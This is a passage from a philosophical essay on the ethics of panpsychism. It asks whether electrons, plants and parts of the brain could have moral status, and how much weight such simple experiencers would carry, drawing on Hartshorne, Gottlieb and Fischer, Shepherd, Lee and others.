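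If one of these accounts works, then how a mind represents things fully explains awareness, and Morozov's complaint that panqualityism only moves the mystery is unfair. But panpsychists' doubts about physicalism apply to these accounts too. We can apparently imagine a brain that contains redness and represents it in whatever way the theory requires, without anyone seeing red. Lewtas thinks there is an explanatory gap between any non-conscious ingredient and consciousness. If we accept a theory with such a gap, he argues, it should be physicalism, which is simpler and has more evidence behind it.

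Valence makes panqualityism harder to believe. We can perhaps make sense of redness that nobody sees, but unpleasantness that isn't unpleasant to anyone is much harder to understand. A panqualityist might say that only the sharpness of a pain exists unfelt, and that it becomes unpleasant when a subject is aware of it and minds it. This is more plausible, but it explains unpleasantness by what complex subjects do with a neutral quality. A panpsychist could give the same explanation and still believe that electrons are conscious.

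## How much simple experiencers would count

A panpsychist who can't rule out that electrons feel pleasure or pain may have to accept that electrons have moral status, but she can still say that they count for very little. On this view, a squirrel matters vastly more than an acorn because its experience is so much richer, and electrons matter so little that most people are nearly right to ignore them.

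The reply keeps experience as the basis of moral status and gives up only the idea that experience separates what matters from what doesn't. But it needs a scale for ranking experiencers, and electrons must rank so low that their enormous numbers don't make up for it.

### A scale of feeling

The American philosopher Charles Hartshorne defended a graded panpsychism in *Physics and Psychics*, decades before the current revival. He held that everything in nature either feels or consists of things that feel. In his view, only "active singulars" feel, meaning unified things with some activity of their own, such as animals, cells and atoms. A chair doesn't feel because it is just a collection of them. He thought that even if a tree feels nothing, its cells may enjoy their activities.

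Hartshorne considered the objection that if feeling is everywhere, the word "feeling" no longer distinguishes anything. Crediting Leibniz, he replied that two contrasts remain: singulars feel and collections don't, and some singulars feel at a much higher level than others. He called mind an "infinite variable", and one of his examples of how it varies is concern for the future. A bird may sit on its eggs with no idea of chicks, because it feels comfortable there and wants to return when something drives it off. That is still a purpose, though a short-range one. Simpler things might have desires that reach only a tiny fraction of a second ahead.

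He also wrote, in *Some Comments on Randall Morris’ Process Philosophy and Political Ideology*, that value is what matters and that it consists of feeling. In *The Rights of the Subhuman World* (1979), he argued that non-human forms of existence have value apart from their usefulness, and that we ought to safeguard it as best we can. If value consists of feeling and feeling has levels, then value presumably has levels too, with atoms near the bottom. But knowing that there are levels doesn't tell us how far apart they are.

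Other philosophers have attributed mind to things throughout nature and rejected any such ranking. Val Plumwood, an Australian ecofeminist, defended "weak panpsychism", the view that natural things have mindlike qualities of their own, which needn't involve experience. She took intentionality to be the mark of mind. In her account, it is a family of features that includes sentience and choice but also mere goal-directedness, which she attributed to plants, rivers and mountains. She thought these features differ in kind, not by degrees along a single axis, so they don't support an "experiential meritocracy with humans at the top".

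Andrews (1998), in *Weak Panpsychism and Environmental Ethics*, replies that widespread mind is compatible with moral hierarchy. We can compare natural things by how many mental capacities they have and by how complex a given capacity is in each. An acorn's only possible goal is to become an oak, whereas a person can choose her goals, find that they conflict, and appeal to a higher goal to resolve the conflict. We can also compare how intricately a being's capacities fit together. Andrews thinks this last comparison matters because we respect a person as a particular individual, not as a bundle of separate capacities.

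Andrews adds that if people and mountains both have minds, they must share the features that make something a mind, and we can compare how far each has them. If they share too little to be compared, it's no longer plausible that both have minds. In *Intentional Recognition and Reductive Rationality*, Plumwood (1998) objected that she had never treated intentionality as the sole criterion of moral worth. She may be right that Andrews misread her, but the comparisons he describes can still be made.

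Andrews shows that a panpsychist can rank experiencers, but not that a higher-ranked being matters more. He doesn't try to defend the claim that having more capacities is enough for higher status. He does suggest that a being with more capacities may have a wider range of interests, but that concerns how much the being can gain or lose, not how much its gains and losses count.

### Lower status or less welfare

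Kagan calls a view hierarchical if it allows some beings' welfare to count for more than others', and unitarian if it doesn't. Singer is a unitarian because he holds that equal interests count equally.

Gottlieb and Fischer illustrate the two views with a choice. Unless we act, 5 humans and 2,500 pigs will each suffer ten minutes of pain of comparable intensity, and we can help only one of the groups. Helping would save each individual 5 units of welfare. On a hierarchical view we might give humans a moral status of 1 and pigs a status of 0.001:

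Humans: 5 units × 1 × 5 individuals = 25

Pigs: 5 units × 0.001 × 2,500 individuals = 12.5

So we should help the humans. A unitarian can't apply that discount, but she can say that pigs have less welfare to lose in the first place. If each pig would lose only 0.005 units, the sums come out the same:

Humans: 5 units × 5 individuals = 25

Pigs: 0.005 units × 2,500 individuals = 12.5

Gottlieb and Fischer don't defend these particular figures. They use them to show that the two views can lead to the same practical conclusion, since dividing any one factor of a product by a thousand also divides the product by a thousand.

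The views still differ on how much each pig loses. On the hierarchical view, each pig loses 5 units, but the loss counts for less. The unitarian has to explain why pain of comparable intensity harms a pig only a thousandth as much as it harms a human. Perhaps the human also dreads the pain beforehand and broods on it afterwards, but it's hard to believe that this makes the harm a thousand times greater. If each pig does lose 5 units, then on the unitarian view the pigs' total loss is 12,500 units and we should help them.

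The disagreement is sharper for electrons. A unitarian who says that electrons hardly count bases this on what their lives are like, so she would have to withdraw the claim if they turned out to be in agony. On the hierarchical view, an electron's agony could be just as bad for the electron as a person's is for the person, and still count for almost nothing. That fits poorly with the reason for basing moral status on experience. Piotr's forgotten hour of pain seemed terrible because of how it felt, and we could judge that without asking what sort of being felt it. So a defender of an experience-based account has good reason to prefer the unitarian version of the reply, provided she can show that electrons have very little welfare.

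### What makes experience richer

Shepherd makes the most detailed proposal for comparing experiencers in *The moral status of conscious subjects*. He objects to theories that assume humans matter most and then look for a feature that would justify this. He prefers to ask what is valuable in a mental life and then see who has it.

Shepherd thinks an experience has value in its own right only if it includes a feeling like the painfulness of pain, the warmth of thinking about a first love or the gnawing of boredom. Once such a feeling is present, everything else in the experience can contribute to its value. For example, watching someone you love suffer is worse than watching a film character suffer, even if the distress alone is similar, because the rest of the experience is so different.

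How good or bad a being's experiences can be therefore depends on its whole mind. Shepherd compares this to a painter in a room, whose pictures depend on her skill but also on the colours, brushes and canvases she finds there. He measures the richness of a mind in three ways. Its *size* is the number of different qualities its experiences can have. Its *complexity* is the number of qualities it can combine in a single experience. Its *coherence* is how well its experiences make sense together over time, as the parts of a story do. He suggests that, at least roughly, the richer a mind is on these measures, the better and the worse its experiences can be.

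An electron would score very low on all of these measures. It might have only a few basic kinds of experience, with little to combine and presumably no memory to connect one moment with the next. We may never be able to say whether bats have richer experience than dogs, because each could score higher on a different measure, but an electron would score lower than either animal on all of them.

Shepherd thinks that variety in an animal's experience adds nothing to how much it counts if the animal has no feelings. He cites Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that spiders may perceive the world in a sophisticated way while being "motivationally robotic", and that snails and their relatives may be the other way round. Shepherd thinks that, if so, we might give snails priority over spiders in animal protection laws.

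The proposal is less convincing about intensity. A creature that could have only one experience, a pain as strong as Piotr's, would have the smallest possible mind and no story about itself. Yet its life seems about as bad as a life can get. Shepherd could answer that much of the awfulness of human agony comes from the rest of the mind, such as the fear that the pain will never stop. That is surely part of it, but agony also tends to crowd out everything else in the mind, and people with greater verbal ability don't usually seem to suffer more when they are in extreme pain.

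A simple experience needn't be faint. People who say that electrons could feel only very faint displeasure usually assume a single scale from rich, vivid experience to poor, dim experience. If richness and intensity can vary independently, we can't infer how strongly an electron feels from its simplicity. Panpsychists can appeal to Lewtas's demand for simplicity here, but explaining Jane's agony over her broken leg might require quite strong ingredients or a great many weak ones, and nobody knows which.

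Shepherd discusses one possible measure of richness, the Perturbational Complexity Index, which indicates how complex the brain's response is when researchers stimulate it, for instance with a magnetic pulse. The index can distinguish waking from dreamless sleep, and it does better than chance at telling apart certain groups of patients with brain injuries. Shepherd admits that it can't yet compare minds with different architectures, and he leaves open how large the gaps in richness between kinds of animal are. He doubts that anyone is yet entitled to say that humans rank above all the others. The index can't rank an electron, because an electron has no brain to stimulate.

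Some theories of consciousness imply that one being can be more conscious than another, regardless of what each is conscious of. Lee argues that anything with some degree of consciousness is simply conscious, just as anything with some mass simply has mass. Whether the degree matters ethically is a further question, so a panpsychist can't assume that an electron matters only slightly because it is only slightly conscious. On the view Lee favours, a less conscious being may have less welfare than a more conscious one, but it is just as much a welfare subject, the kind of thing that can have welfare.

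### Reasons for a lower status

Someone who finds it too hard to show that electrons have little welfare might return to the hierarchical view and give their welfare less weight, but she then has to say what the lower weight is based on. Kagan bases moral status partly on a being's capacity for welfare. Gottlieb and Fischer find this strange and suspect that it counts the same difference twice, because it implies that since a pig can't have as much welfare as a human, the welfare it does have also matters less.

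The table shows how much the total at stake in the pig example depends on the way of counting. Gottlieb and Fischer give the total of 25 and both totals of 12.5, and the other two follow from the same figures.

| Group and method | Loss per individual | Status | Individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Pigs, no adjustment | 5 | 1 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Pigs, lower status only | 5 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 12.5 |
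| Pigs, less welfare only | 0.005 | 1 | 2,500 | 12.5 |
| Pigs, both | 0.005 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 0.0125 |

Either adjustment alone makes the humans' claim twice as strong as the pigs'. Together they make it 2,000 times as strong, though both rest only on pigs' smaller capacity for welfare.

Kagan can reply that a being's capacity for welfare differs from the amount of welfare it stands to lose on some occasion. If a woman and a dog have toothaches that reduce their welfare equally, the woman's greater capacity hasn't yet been counted. So using it to set her status isn't, strictly, double counting. But it is still hard to see why her toothache should matter more because she could have suffered worse on some other occasion.

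Gottlieb and Fischer explore another basis for moral status, which is whether a being can be replaced. A new rosemary bush can perfectly replace one that dies, but having another child doesn't make up for losing the first. If nothing can replace a human but any electron can replace any other, our reasons to look after humans might be so pervasive that we could ignore electrons in practice.

It is difficult to explain what makes someone irreplaceable without implying that electrons are irreplaceable too. The most plausible explanation is consciousness, because each conscious being has its own view of the world, but according to panpsychism, so does each electron. If being irreplaceable requires self-consciousness instead, babies are probably replaceable, which is very hard to accept. Requiring self-consciousness might not exclude electrons either, because many philosophers think that every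 experience includes some minimal awareness of oneself as having it. If that awareness is part of all human experience, the panpsychists' demand for an explanation without gaps may commit them to saying that electrons have it too.

A panpsychist could resist the last step by requiring a fuller self-consciousness, such as the ability to think of oneself as having a past and a future. Electrons presumably lack that ability, but so do babies. She could also point out that electrons are all exactly alike, and so are interchangeable if anything is. They are interchangeable to anyone who needs an electron, but if an electron has a life that can go well or badly for it, creating another does nothing for the one that is gone. Similarly, we don't think the death of an identical twin is less of a loss because the other twin survives.

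### Lives as long as the universe

The unitarian relies on electrons having only a tiny capacity for welfare. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that this capacity depends on a being's lifespan as well as its welfare range. Humans live for decades, whereas electrons last as long as the universe. If Lewtas is right that basic things have their basic experiences continuously, electrons also have no periods without experience, such as dreamless sleep. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that if electrons can have any welfare at all, each may have a far greater capacity for it than any human.

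This report's own rough figures illustrate the point. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old and a long human life is about 80 years, so an electron that has existed nearly from the start has already lasted some 170 million times as long as a person. Its capacity for welfare so far would be smaller than a human's over a lifetime only if its welfare range were less than about a 170-millionth of a human's, and its future may be much longer than its past.

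This result is surprising, but it has limited bearing on most choices. When we decide whom to spare ten minutes of pain, what matters is how much each would suffer in that time, not how much welfare each could accumulate over a lifetime. A tortoise's pain isn't worse just because tortoises live long. Lifespan matters when an act would end a life or change all that remains of it.

Hartshorne thought that electrons may lack enduring identity. If so, what seems to be one electron's long life would be a series of brief experiencers, none with a large capacity for welfare. But if we simply add up welfare, it makes no difference whether it belongs to one long-lived subject or to many brief ones. The better reply is that adding more of the same faint experience doesn't keep making a life more valuable. Many people wouldn't give up an ordinary human life for a vastly longer one in which they felt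 only a slight, pleasant warmth. Shepherd's requirement of coherence helps explain this preference, since such a life has no story. Anyone who gives this reply, however, has to reject the view that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments.

### 2 × 10²⁸ electrons

Each electron might count for almost nothing and electrons might still count for a great deal together. A rough calculation, which comes from none of these authors, shows how small "almost nothing" would have to be. A person who weighs 70 kilograms contains about 2 × 10²⁸ electrons. Suppose that something would affect the person and all of her electrons, and that each electron's stake in it counts for some fraction *f* of hers. Together the electrons outweigh her if

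*f* × 2 × 10²⁸ > 1

which is true whenever *f* is greater than about 5 × 10⁻²⁹.

That is far less than the weight of the pigs in Gottlieb and Fischer's example, which counted for a thousandth as much as humans. Suppose an electron counts for a trillionth of a trillionth (10⁻²⁴) as much as a human. The electrons in one human body would then matter as much as 20,000 people, and those in a ten-gram pebble about as much as three. So the panpsychist needs to claim that an electron's weight is smaller than nearly any fraction that would naturally occur to anyone.

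She could insist on such a claim, because nothing rules out a fraction of 10⁻⁴⁰, and Hartshorne's infinite variable allows it. But if she chooses the fraction only because it makes people count for more, she is starting from the conclusion that humans matter most and looking for support, which is what Shepherd objects to.

Counting possible experiences is one way to get an independent reason, but it's a poor measure of welfare. If an experience can have 94 separate features, each present or absent, they can combine in 2⁹⁴ ways, or about 2 × 10²⁸. A human mind surely has more than 94 such features, so on this measure the gap between a person and an electron is easily large enough. But each added feature doubles the number of possible experiences, and no one thinks that learning to taste coriander doubles how much a person can suffer.

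The panpsychist might instead deny that small stakes add up in this way. Many people think that no number of mild headaches would be as bad as one person's death, and the panpsychist could say the same about the faint displeasures of electrons. This answer is attractive but faces a well-known difficulty. It seems worse for ten people to suffer a pain than for one person to suffer a very slightly stronger one. Repeating that comparison enough times takes us from one person in agony to an enormous number of beings with barely noticeable discomfort, and each step seems to make things worse. To deny that the last situation is worse than the first, one has to find a step that doesn't make things worse, and no step looks special.

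This difficulty isn't unique to panpsychism, since headaches raise it too. For most people, it's a puzzle about huge imaginary populations. But if panpsychism is true and electrons feel anything good or bad, every chair contains a real population of that size.

### Adding zeros to an average

The calculation about electrons in a body assumes that their experience can be good or bad for them. Lee suggests that if it never is, each electron's welfare is always exactly zero. Their total welfare would then also be zero, however many there are, so it seems that electrons could be included in ethics without changing our other moral judgments.

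Beings with zero welfare don't change the total when we add welfare up, but they can change the average. Some theories of population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different inhabitants, judge a world by its average welfare. Lee holds that beings at level zero count towards that average, whereas things with no welfare level don't. This was one reason for distinguishing Zero, who experiences only grey, from a stone. If electrons are like Zero, counting them would greatly change the average.

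Suppose, with invented figures, that a world contains one person whose welfare is 10, and that we could add someone whose welfare would be 5. The average would fall:

Before: 10 ÷ 1 = 10

After: (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5

Now suppose that the same world also contains a trillion experiencers at level zero. The average would rise:

Before: 10 ÷ (10¹² + 1) ≈ 1 × 10⁻¹¹

After: 15 ÷ (10¹² + 2) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

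Nothing has changed for either person, and nothing is good or bad for any of the trillion. Yet the view that implied we should not add the second person now implies that we should. This is because adding a life raises the average whenever that life is better than the average, and a trillion zeros bring the average down almost to zero.

One of the main attractions of averaging is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Compare ten billion people at level 100 with ten trillion people at level 1. The averages are 100 and 1, so averaging ranks the smaller population higher. But suppose we add 2 × 10²⁸ experiencers at level zero to each world, about the number of electrons in one human body. The averages become about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so averaging now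 ranks the larger population higher.

Lee notes that beings like Zero also affect "variable value" views, on which an extra life adds less value the more lives there already are. These views are meant to work like adding up welfare when a population is small and more like averaging it when the population is large. If every electron belongs to the population, the population is never small, so these views would always work more like averaging.

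A defender of averaging could count each electron as a tiny fraction of a welfare subject and weight it accordingly in the average. But Lee's view doesn't support this, since it holds that degrees of consciousness don make something more or less of a welfare subject, and the fraction would again have to be absurdly small. A narrow sentientist can leave electrons out of the average if they feel neither pleasure nor pain. Others may take the result as another reason to reject averaging, which already makes the value of a new life depend on how complete strangers are doing. Adding up welfare avoids the problem, but only if each electron's welfare is zero or so close to zero that the total for 10²⁸ electrons is still very small.

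## Whether we could act for the sake of simple experiencers

Even if the total welfare of electrons were enormous, it would be relevant to our choices only if those choices changed it and we could tell whether the change was for the better. Gottlieb and Fischer argue that we can't tell. If they are right, a panpsychist can accept that electrons have moral status, even quite a lot of it, and go on living as before.

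### Killing an electron

Everything we do moves electrons, but moving something doesn't necessarily make its life go better or worse. If Lewtas is right that a basic thing has its basic experiences all the time, pouring water from a kettle into a cup changes nothing for the electrons in the water. Destroying an electron looks more serious, and physicists know how to do it. In pair annihilation, an electron meets a positron, its antimatter counterpart, and both disappear and two photons (particles of light) take their place.

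Gottlieb and Fischer have particle accelerators in mind, but hospitals destroy electrons too. In a PET scan, a patient receives a radioactive tracer that emits positrons, and nearly every positron soon destroys an electron. A typical dose starts at about 370 million decays a second, and that rate halves every 110 minutes, so one dose eventually destroys more than three trillion electrons.

Annihilation may happen too fast for an electron to feel anything, but a painless death can still be bad. On the deprivationist view, death harms someone if it takes away a good future and benefits them if it spares them a bad one, and the same would be true of an electron's annihilation. Epicureans deny that death is good or bad for the one who dies, so on their view annihilation neither harms nor benefits an electron. Electrons may also turn out not to be fundamental, and we might be unable to affect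 the welfare of whatever is.

Gottlieb and Fischer put most weight on the simpler difficulty that we have no idea what sort of future an electron has. If eels avoided one another, a biologist could sensibly infer that they dislike each other's company, because their physiology and evolutionary history make such a dislike probable. Nothing similar supports this inference about electrons.

We could know what is ultimately good or bad for simple experiencers without knowing what brings it about. The philosopher Eden Lin argues that whatever is fundamentally good for one welfare subject is good for all of them, even those that can never have it. If Lin is right and pain is bad for people, it is also bad for electrons, but we don't know what, if anything, causes them pain.

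Panpsychists often count photons among the fundamental things that are conscious. If photons are conscious, annihilation replaces two experiencers with two others, and nobody knows whether it is better to be an electron or a photon. Gottlieb and Fischer don't discuss this complication.

### When unknown welfare cancels out

Suppose a doctor can give a patient treatment A, which would benefit her by 10 units, or treatment B, which would benefit her by 4. Neither treatment creates or destroys any electrons or changes what they feel. Let *E* be the total welfare of all the electrons there are, which nobody knows:

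Treatment A: 10 + *E*

Treatment B: 4 + *E*

Difference: (10 + *E*) − (4 + *E*) = 6

A would be better by 6 whether *E* were a trillion or minus a trillion. If electrons always have the same experiences, the same reasoning applies to nearly everything people do, because cooking, driving and felling trees rearrange electrons without creating or destroying a significant number of them.

The cancellation fails if treatment A includes a PET scan. Call the scan's effect on total electron welfare *D*. The difference between the treatments is now 6 + *D*, and *D* appears on only one side of the comparison. Gottlieb and Fischer reply that we can't harm or benefit electrons *in expectation*, even if we do so in fact. One way to make this precise is to say that *D* is as likely to be a gain of some size *d* as a loss of the same size:

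½ × *d* + ½ × (−*d*) = 0

The expected difference is then 6 again, and the doctor should choose A.

But this result depends on the odds being exactly even. Suppose the scan destroys three trillion electrons, and each has a future worth either a millionth of a unit or minus a millionth. If the doctor thinks it 50.0001% likely that their futures are good, the expected loss is

(0.500001 − 0.499999) × 3 × 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 6

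which wipes out the whole advantage of treatment A. And some people do think the odds favour one side. Tomasik suggests that any net force on a particle might be a sign of dissatisfaction, whereas Roelofs and Kuske mention an argument by Shupe and Giberman that a panpsychist world might be the best of all possible worlds, given certain formal assumptions about parts and value.

Gottlieb and Fischer could answer that we know too little to justify any exact probability, whether 50% or 50.0001%. That seems right, but it changes their conclusion slightly. We could say only that we have no reason to think the scan's effect on electrons is good rather than bad, not that its expected effect is zero. This is probably enough for the doctor to ignore the effect. When she saves a child, she doesn't ask whether one of the child's distant descendants will be a tyrant or a great benefactor, though either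 would matter far more than anything else she does that day.

### Caution needs a direction

Morozov draws nearly the opposite lesson from our ignorance. He imagines a slime, a primitive jelly-like creature with no cognitive abilities, and supposes that we don't know whether it can feel pain. He thinks it would be prudent to limit our dealings with it. If electrons might have pleasant, unpleasant or motivating experiences, we should limit our dealings with them too.

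His advice makes sense for the slime because we can leave it alone and have some idea of what might hurt a soft body. But we can't leave electrons alone, because even a person sitting still moves countless electrons with every breath. It also isn't obviously kind to spare an electron from annihilation, since that prolongs whatever life it has.

The same problem arises for legal precautions. *What are the Ethical Implications of Panpsychism?* (Zakeri, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who says that we shouldn't require absolute certainty that a species is sentient before giving it some legal protection. This is good advice for crabs, because we know of ways to protect them, such as not boiling them alive, but nobody would know what a law protecting electrons should require.

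But Morozov's argument has a better version. Most people think you shouldn't press a button for fun if it has even odds of giving a stranger an electric shock or an equally intense pleasure. If avoiding harm matters more than doing good, an act can be wrong even when its expected effect on welfare is zero, and we have some reason not to annihilate electrons needlessly.

I don't think this reason would change much in practice. Doctors order PET scans for medical reasons, and if electrons otherwise feel the same whatever we do, the reason applies only to the few activities that destroy them. Gottlieb and Fischer mention that a panpsychist might have reason not to build antimatter engines. Someone who worries about pressing the button might agree, but how much that worry should count against a useful engine depends on how much each electron matters, and no one has a credible way to work that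 out.

### A duty to find out?

If we don't know how to help electrons, perhaps we should try to find out. There are so many of them that even a slim chance of success might seem to justify spending huge sums on the research. Panpsychism would then have radical practical consequences after all.

Gottlieb and Fischer reply that this objection depends on some kind of maximising decision theory, on which a large enough possible benefit can justify an act however unlikely it is to succeed. Such theories are controversial. Someone who follows one consistently might have to hand over her savings to a stranger who promises a large enough reward. And the chance of learning about electron welfare seems extremely small, since nobody has any idea how to begin.

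A maximiser could still ask what we would do with the answer, since research helps electrons only if its results could lead us to treat them differently. Suppose physicists discovered that every electron is in constant misery. They could destroy some electrons with positrons, but making a positron by turning energy into matter also makes an electron, so they would end up with as many electrons as they started with. There might be some other way to help, so the research would still have some value. But a maximiser also has to compare it with research on insects, whose welfare we might actually improve.

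This seems a good enough reason not to fund a laboratory to study the welfare of electrons, but a much weaker reason not to think about the question at all. A philosopher who found a promising method would have good reason to pursue it.

### What we can do to a plant

We know much more about what damages a plant, and even a single plant cell can burst or starve. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that if plants are conscious and all conscious beings are welfare subjects, we can presumably tell much more easily when we are harming them. So we may have reasons, even if very weak ones, to treat plants differently.

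Damage to a plant may not feel bad to it, but we don't need certainty to act for its sake. If an infection is even somewhat more likely to feel bad than good to an oak, concern for the oak counts against infecting it. Zakeri goes further and says that cutting off a tree's branches, other than to prune it, makes the tree suffer. That is too confident. The exception for pruning is also more plausible for the tree than for its cells, since the cells in a pruned branch die regardless of why it was cut.

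In The Panpsycast's *An Extract from Episode 25, Philip Goff and David Papineau Debate*, a podcast transcript, Goff says that he would probably be a vegetarian if he weren't a panpsychist. If animals were conscious and plants weren't, he would have a good dividing line. But he is very confident that plants are conscious too, and people have to eat something. When the host suggests giving priority to beings that can feel pain, Goff answers that it isn't obvious to him that trees don't feel pain.

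This is a strange reason to eat meat, because some meals could do far more harm than others even if there is no line between what we may kill and what we may not. A pig eats more than twice its own weight in feed before slaughter, so someone worried about plants has a reason to eat them directly. Goff does say that he takes animal suffering into account, and David Papineau, his opponent in the debate, thinks we should focus on it. Papineau recommends studying how bees behave, including what attracts and repels them, and then asking whether a given treatment makes them suffer. He thinks the further question of whether bees are conscious is a distraction. His advice is useful to panpsychists, who think they already know whether bees are conscious.

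Zakeri offers vegetarians a partial defense. Harvesting vegetables means taking parts of living plants, but he suggests that ripe fruit and seeds lack organic life and are closer to inanimate objects. The biology is doubtful, because a viable seed contains a living embryo and the cells of a ripe apple still respire. A better argument is that picking an apple does the tree little or no damage. That would make some meals easier to defend than others, though it wouldn't justify eating carrots.

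### Forests, vases and the universe

Other panpsychists focus less on what we eat than on nature as a whole. Skrbina (2013), in *Ethics, Eco-Philosophy, and Universal Sympathy*, argues that everything in nature has intrinsic value and calls the resulting ethics "universal sympathy". He builds on the philosopher Henryk Skolimowski, who thought we should see the world as a sanctuary rather than a machine. Mathews also draws on panpsychism in environmental ethics, but she thinks things can matter only to selves, such as organisms.

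Mathews's restriction makes her view easier to act on. A forester who wants to respect an oak's ends can find out what the oak needs to flourish. Sympathy for a boulder gives much less guidance. Frost will eventually split the boulder, and it is unclear whether we should protect it or accept splitting as part of a boulder's natural course.

Roelofs and Kuske cite a related doubt from the philosopher Simon James. From a detached point of view, a china vase that gets chipped has only changed from one state to another. We call the change damage because of our own ideas about what a vase should be like. If universalism is true and the vase is conscious, the chip might bother it, please it or make no difference to it, and we can't tell which by looking at the vase. So even if everything has moral status, we may know no more about how to benefit a vase than about how to benefit an electron.

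Zakeri accepts a version of the genetic argument, so he holds that fundamental particles would have moral status. But he thinks this has no practical consequences, since we can't tell what makes particles better or worse off. On the panpsychist views that also make larger objects conscious, he thinks we have duties to animals and plants but none to stones or pieces of wood, even though stones and wood would also have moral status.

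These results assume a broadly utilitarian ethics in which moral status depends on welfare. Zakeri notes that if moral status depends instead on being a moral agent, as in some theories inspired by Kant, conscious particles don't have it, because nobody supposes they are agents. The universe might be an exception, since Goff has defended a view on which it acts for reasons.

Zakeri thinks that the universe's pleasure and pain grow with those of the beings in it, so we act for its sake by making those beings happier. He adds that, on a unitarian view, the universe's enormous capacity for welfare means we should put its interests first if they conflict with a human being's. But if the universe fares well only when its inhabitants do, it's hard to see what this conflict could be, apart from the familiar one between one person and everybody else.

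### Conservative, moderate and radical results

Roelofs and Kuske sort the possible consequences of panpsychism into three kinds, using terms adapted from Kammerer. A conservative result leaves our ethics as it was. A moderate result changes it significantly but stays within fairly familiar options, such as moral concern for all living things. A radical result overturns our everyday ways of thinking. The table shows how the result depends on the panpsychist's other views.

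| What is conscious | What gives moral status | Where pleasure and pain begin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Any experience | Makes no difference | Radical: everything has moral status |
| Everything | Pleasure or pain | In everything | Radical: everything has moral status |
| Fundamental things and some larger ones | Any experience | Makes no difference | Radical: every fundamental thing has moral status |
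| Fundamental things and some larger ones | Pleasure or pain | In fundamental things | Radical: every fundamental thing has moral status |
| Fundamental things and some larger ones | Pleasure or pain | In living things | Moderate: plants and other organisms have moral status |
| Fundamental things and some larger ones | Pleasure or pain | In nervous systems | Moderate: the case for animals such as insects is stronger |
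| Fundamental things and some larger ones | Pleasure or pain | Only in animals that we already think matter | Conservative |

A panpsychist can also get a conservative result by denying that moral status has anything to do with consciousness. Roelofs and Kuske suspect that few will want to, because panpsychists argue for their view by treating consciousness as a deep and important feature of the world.

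Roelofs and Kuske expect mostly moderate results. Since panpsychists need less evidence than others to conclude that an ant is conscious, they suggest that a typical panpsychist will be confident that insects matter and unsure about plants, whereas others may be confident about mammals and birds and unsure about insects. This is plausible as a description of panpsychists, but the evidence that an ant feels *pain* doesn't obviously get stronger just because its particles feel something.

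Gottlieb and Fischer's argument doesn't change which row of the table anyone belongs in. A panpsychist who thinks that electrons have moral status still has a radical view of what matters, even if she never acts on it. Roelofs and Kuske call this a "disquieting result", because a vast number of things would matter and we couldn't tell whether we were treating them wonderfully or horribly. They also think it would be odd for someone to come to believe that the whole world is conscious and not change how she lives.

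### Does this answer the argument?

The reductio rests on the premise that electrons have no moral status, and our inability to help them doesn't show whether that premise is true. Gottlieb and Fischer compare electrons to sentient aliens outside our light cone, whom nothing we do now could ever affect. Such aliens would matter as much as anyone, even though we could ignore them when deciding what to do.

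The comparison does remove one reason for thinking that electrons can't matter, which is that we would have to take constant care for their sake. But someone may find it absurd in itself that a thing as simple as an electron matters, and learning that we needn't do anything about it doesn't address that objection.

It helps even less with the squirrel and the acorn. Stepping on the squirrel is wrong because it hurts the squirrel, and our knowing this is at most part of why we are to blame. Our ignorance of what acorns like would excuse us for stepping on one, but it wouldn't explain why the squirrel matters more.

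To test how much the reply depends on our ignorance, suppose physicists discovered that electrons suffer in copper wire and are content in aluminium. Panpsychists who think that electrons matter would then have a reason to rewire every city on earth, perhaps a very strong one given the number of electrons. If rewiring them still seems absurd when we really suppose that the electrons are suffering, the critic's objection never depended on what we can know about electrons. If it seems right, the critic was wrong to find electrons' moral status absurd, and the panpsychist didn't need to appeal to our ignorance to defend it.

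## Experiencers inside experiencers

If consciousness is widespread, parts of a woman's brain may be conscious in their own right, with experiences a lot like hers. These parts could feel pain, so they could have moral status even if it requires pleasure, pain or motivation. Their experience might be nearly as rich as hers, and if so, their moral weight wouldn't be negligible. We would also have some idea of what is bad for them, since a headache is presumably unpleasant for anything that feels it. Panpsychists therefore have much less reason to claim ignorance about these parts than about electrons, which are so unlike anything we know how to help.

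### How small experiencers make a large one

Panpsychists think a person's experience comes from many tiny experiences, but it's hard to see how. William James pointed out in 1890 that if you give twelve men one word each of a twelve-word sentence, nobody ends up conscious of the whole sentence. Philosophers call this the combination problem. The ethical implications of each proposed solution depend on what happens to the small experiencers.

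According to constitutive panpsychism, a person's consciousness consists of the consciousness of smaller things, suitably arranged, so the small experiencers persist inside the large one. On non-constitutive views, human and animal subjects are fundamental too, so there is no need to explain how smaller subjects add up to them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem*). Mørch and the philosopher William Seager have defended a fusion view, on which the small experiencers cease to exist when the large one forms. Integrated information theory also avoids experiencers inside experiencers, because under it only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious.

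If small experiencers persist, there are probably medium-sized ones too. The blog post *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* sets out Roelofs's case for universalism, which is that no sharp line separates conscious from non-conscious systems. It would be especially hard to draw one between a whole brain and the same brain minus one neuron, and universalists accept that both are conscious. In *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024), Roelofs argues that many overlapping minds are no more of a problem than many overlapping physical objects.

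Physicalists have this problem as well as panpsychists. In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter imagines a computer stimulating an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat. If physicalism is true, the duplicate is plausibly conscious. Cutter thinks exact duplicates can't differ in whether they are conscious, so your brain must be conscious in addition to you. The same reasoning applies to your brain minus one neuron. He takes this as a reason to prefer dualism.

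### A letter from the visual cortex

Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, describes what life might be like for one of these inner experiencers. Much of the article is a letter that Coleman claims to have received from his visual cortex, which calls itself Vincent.

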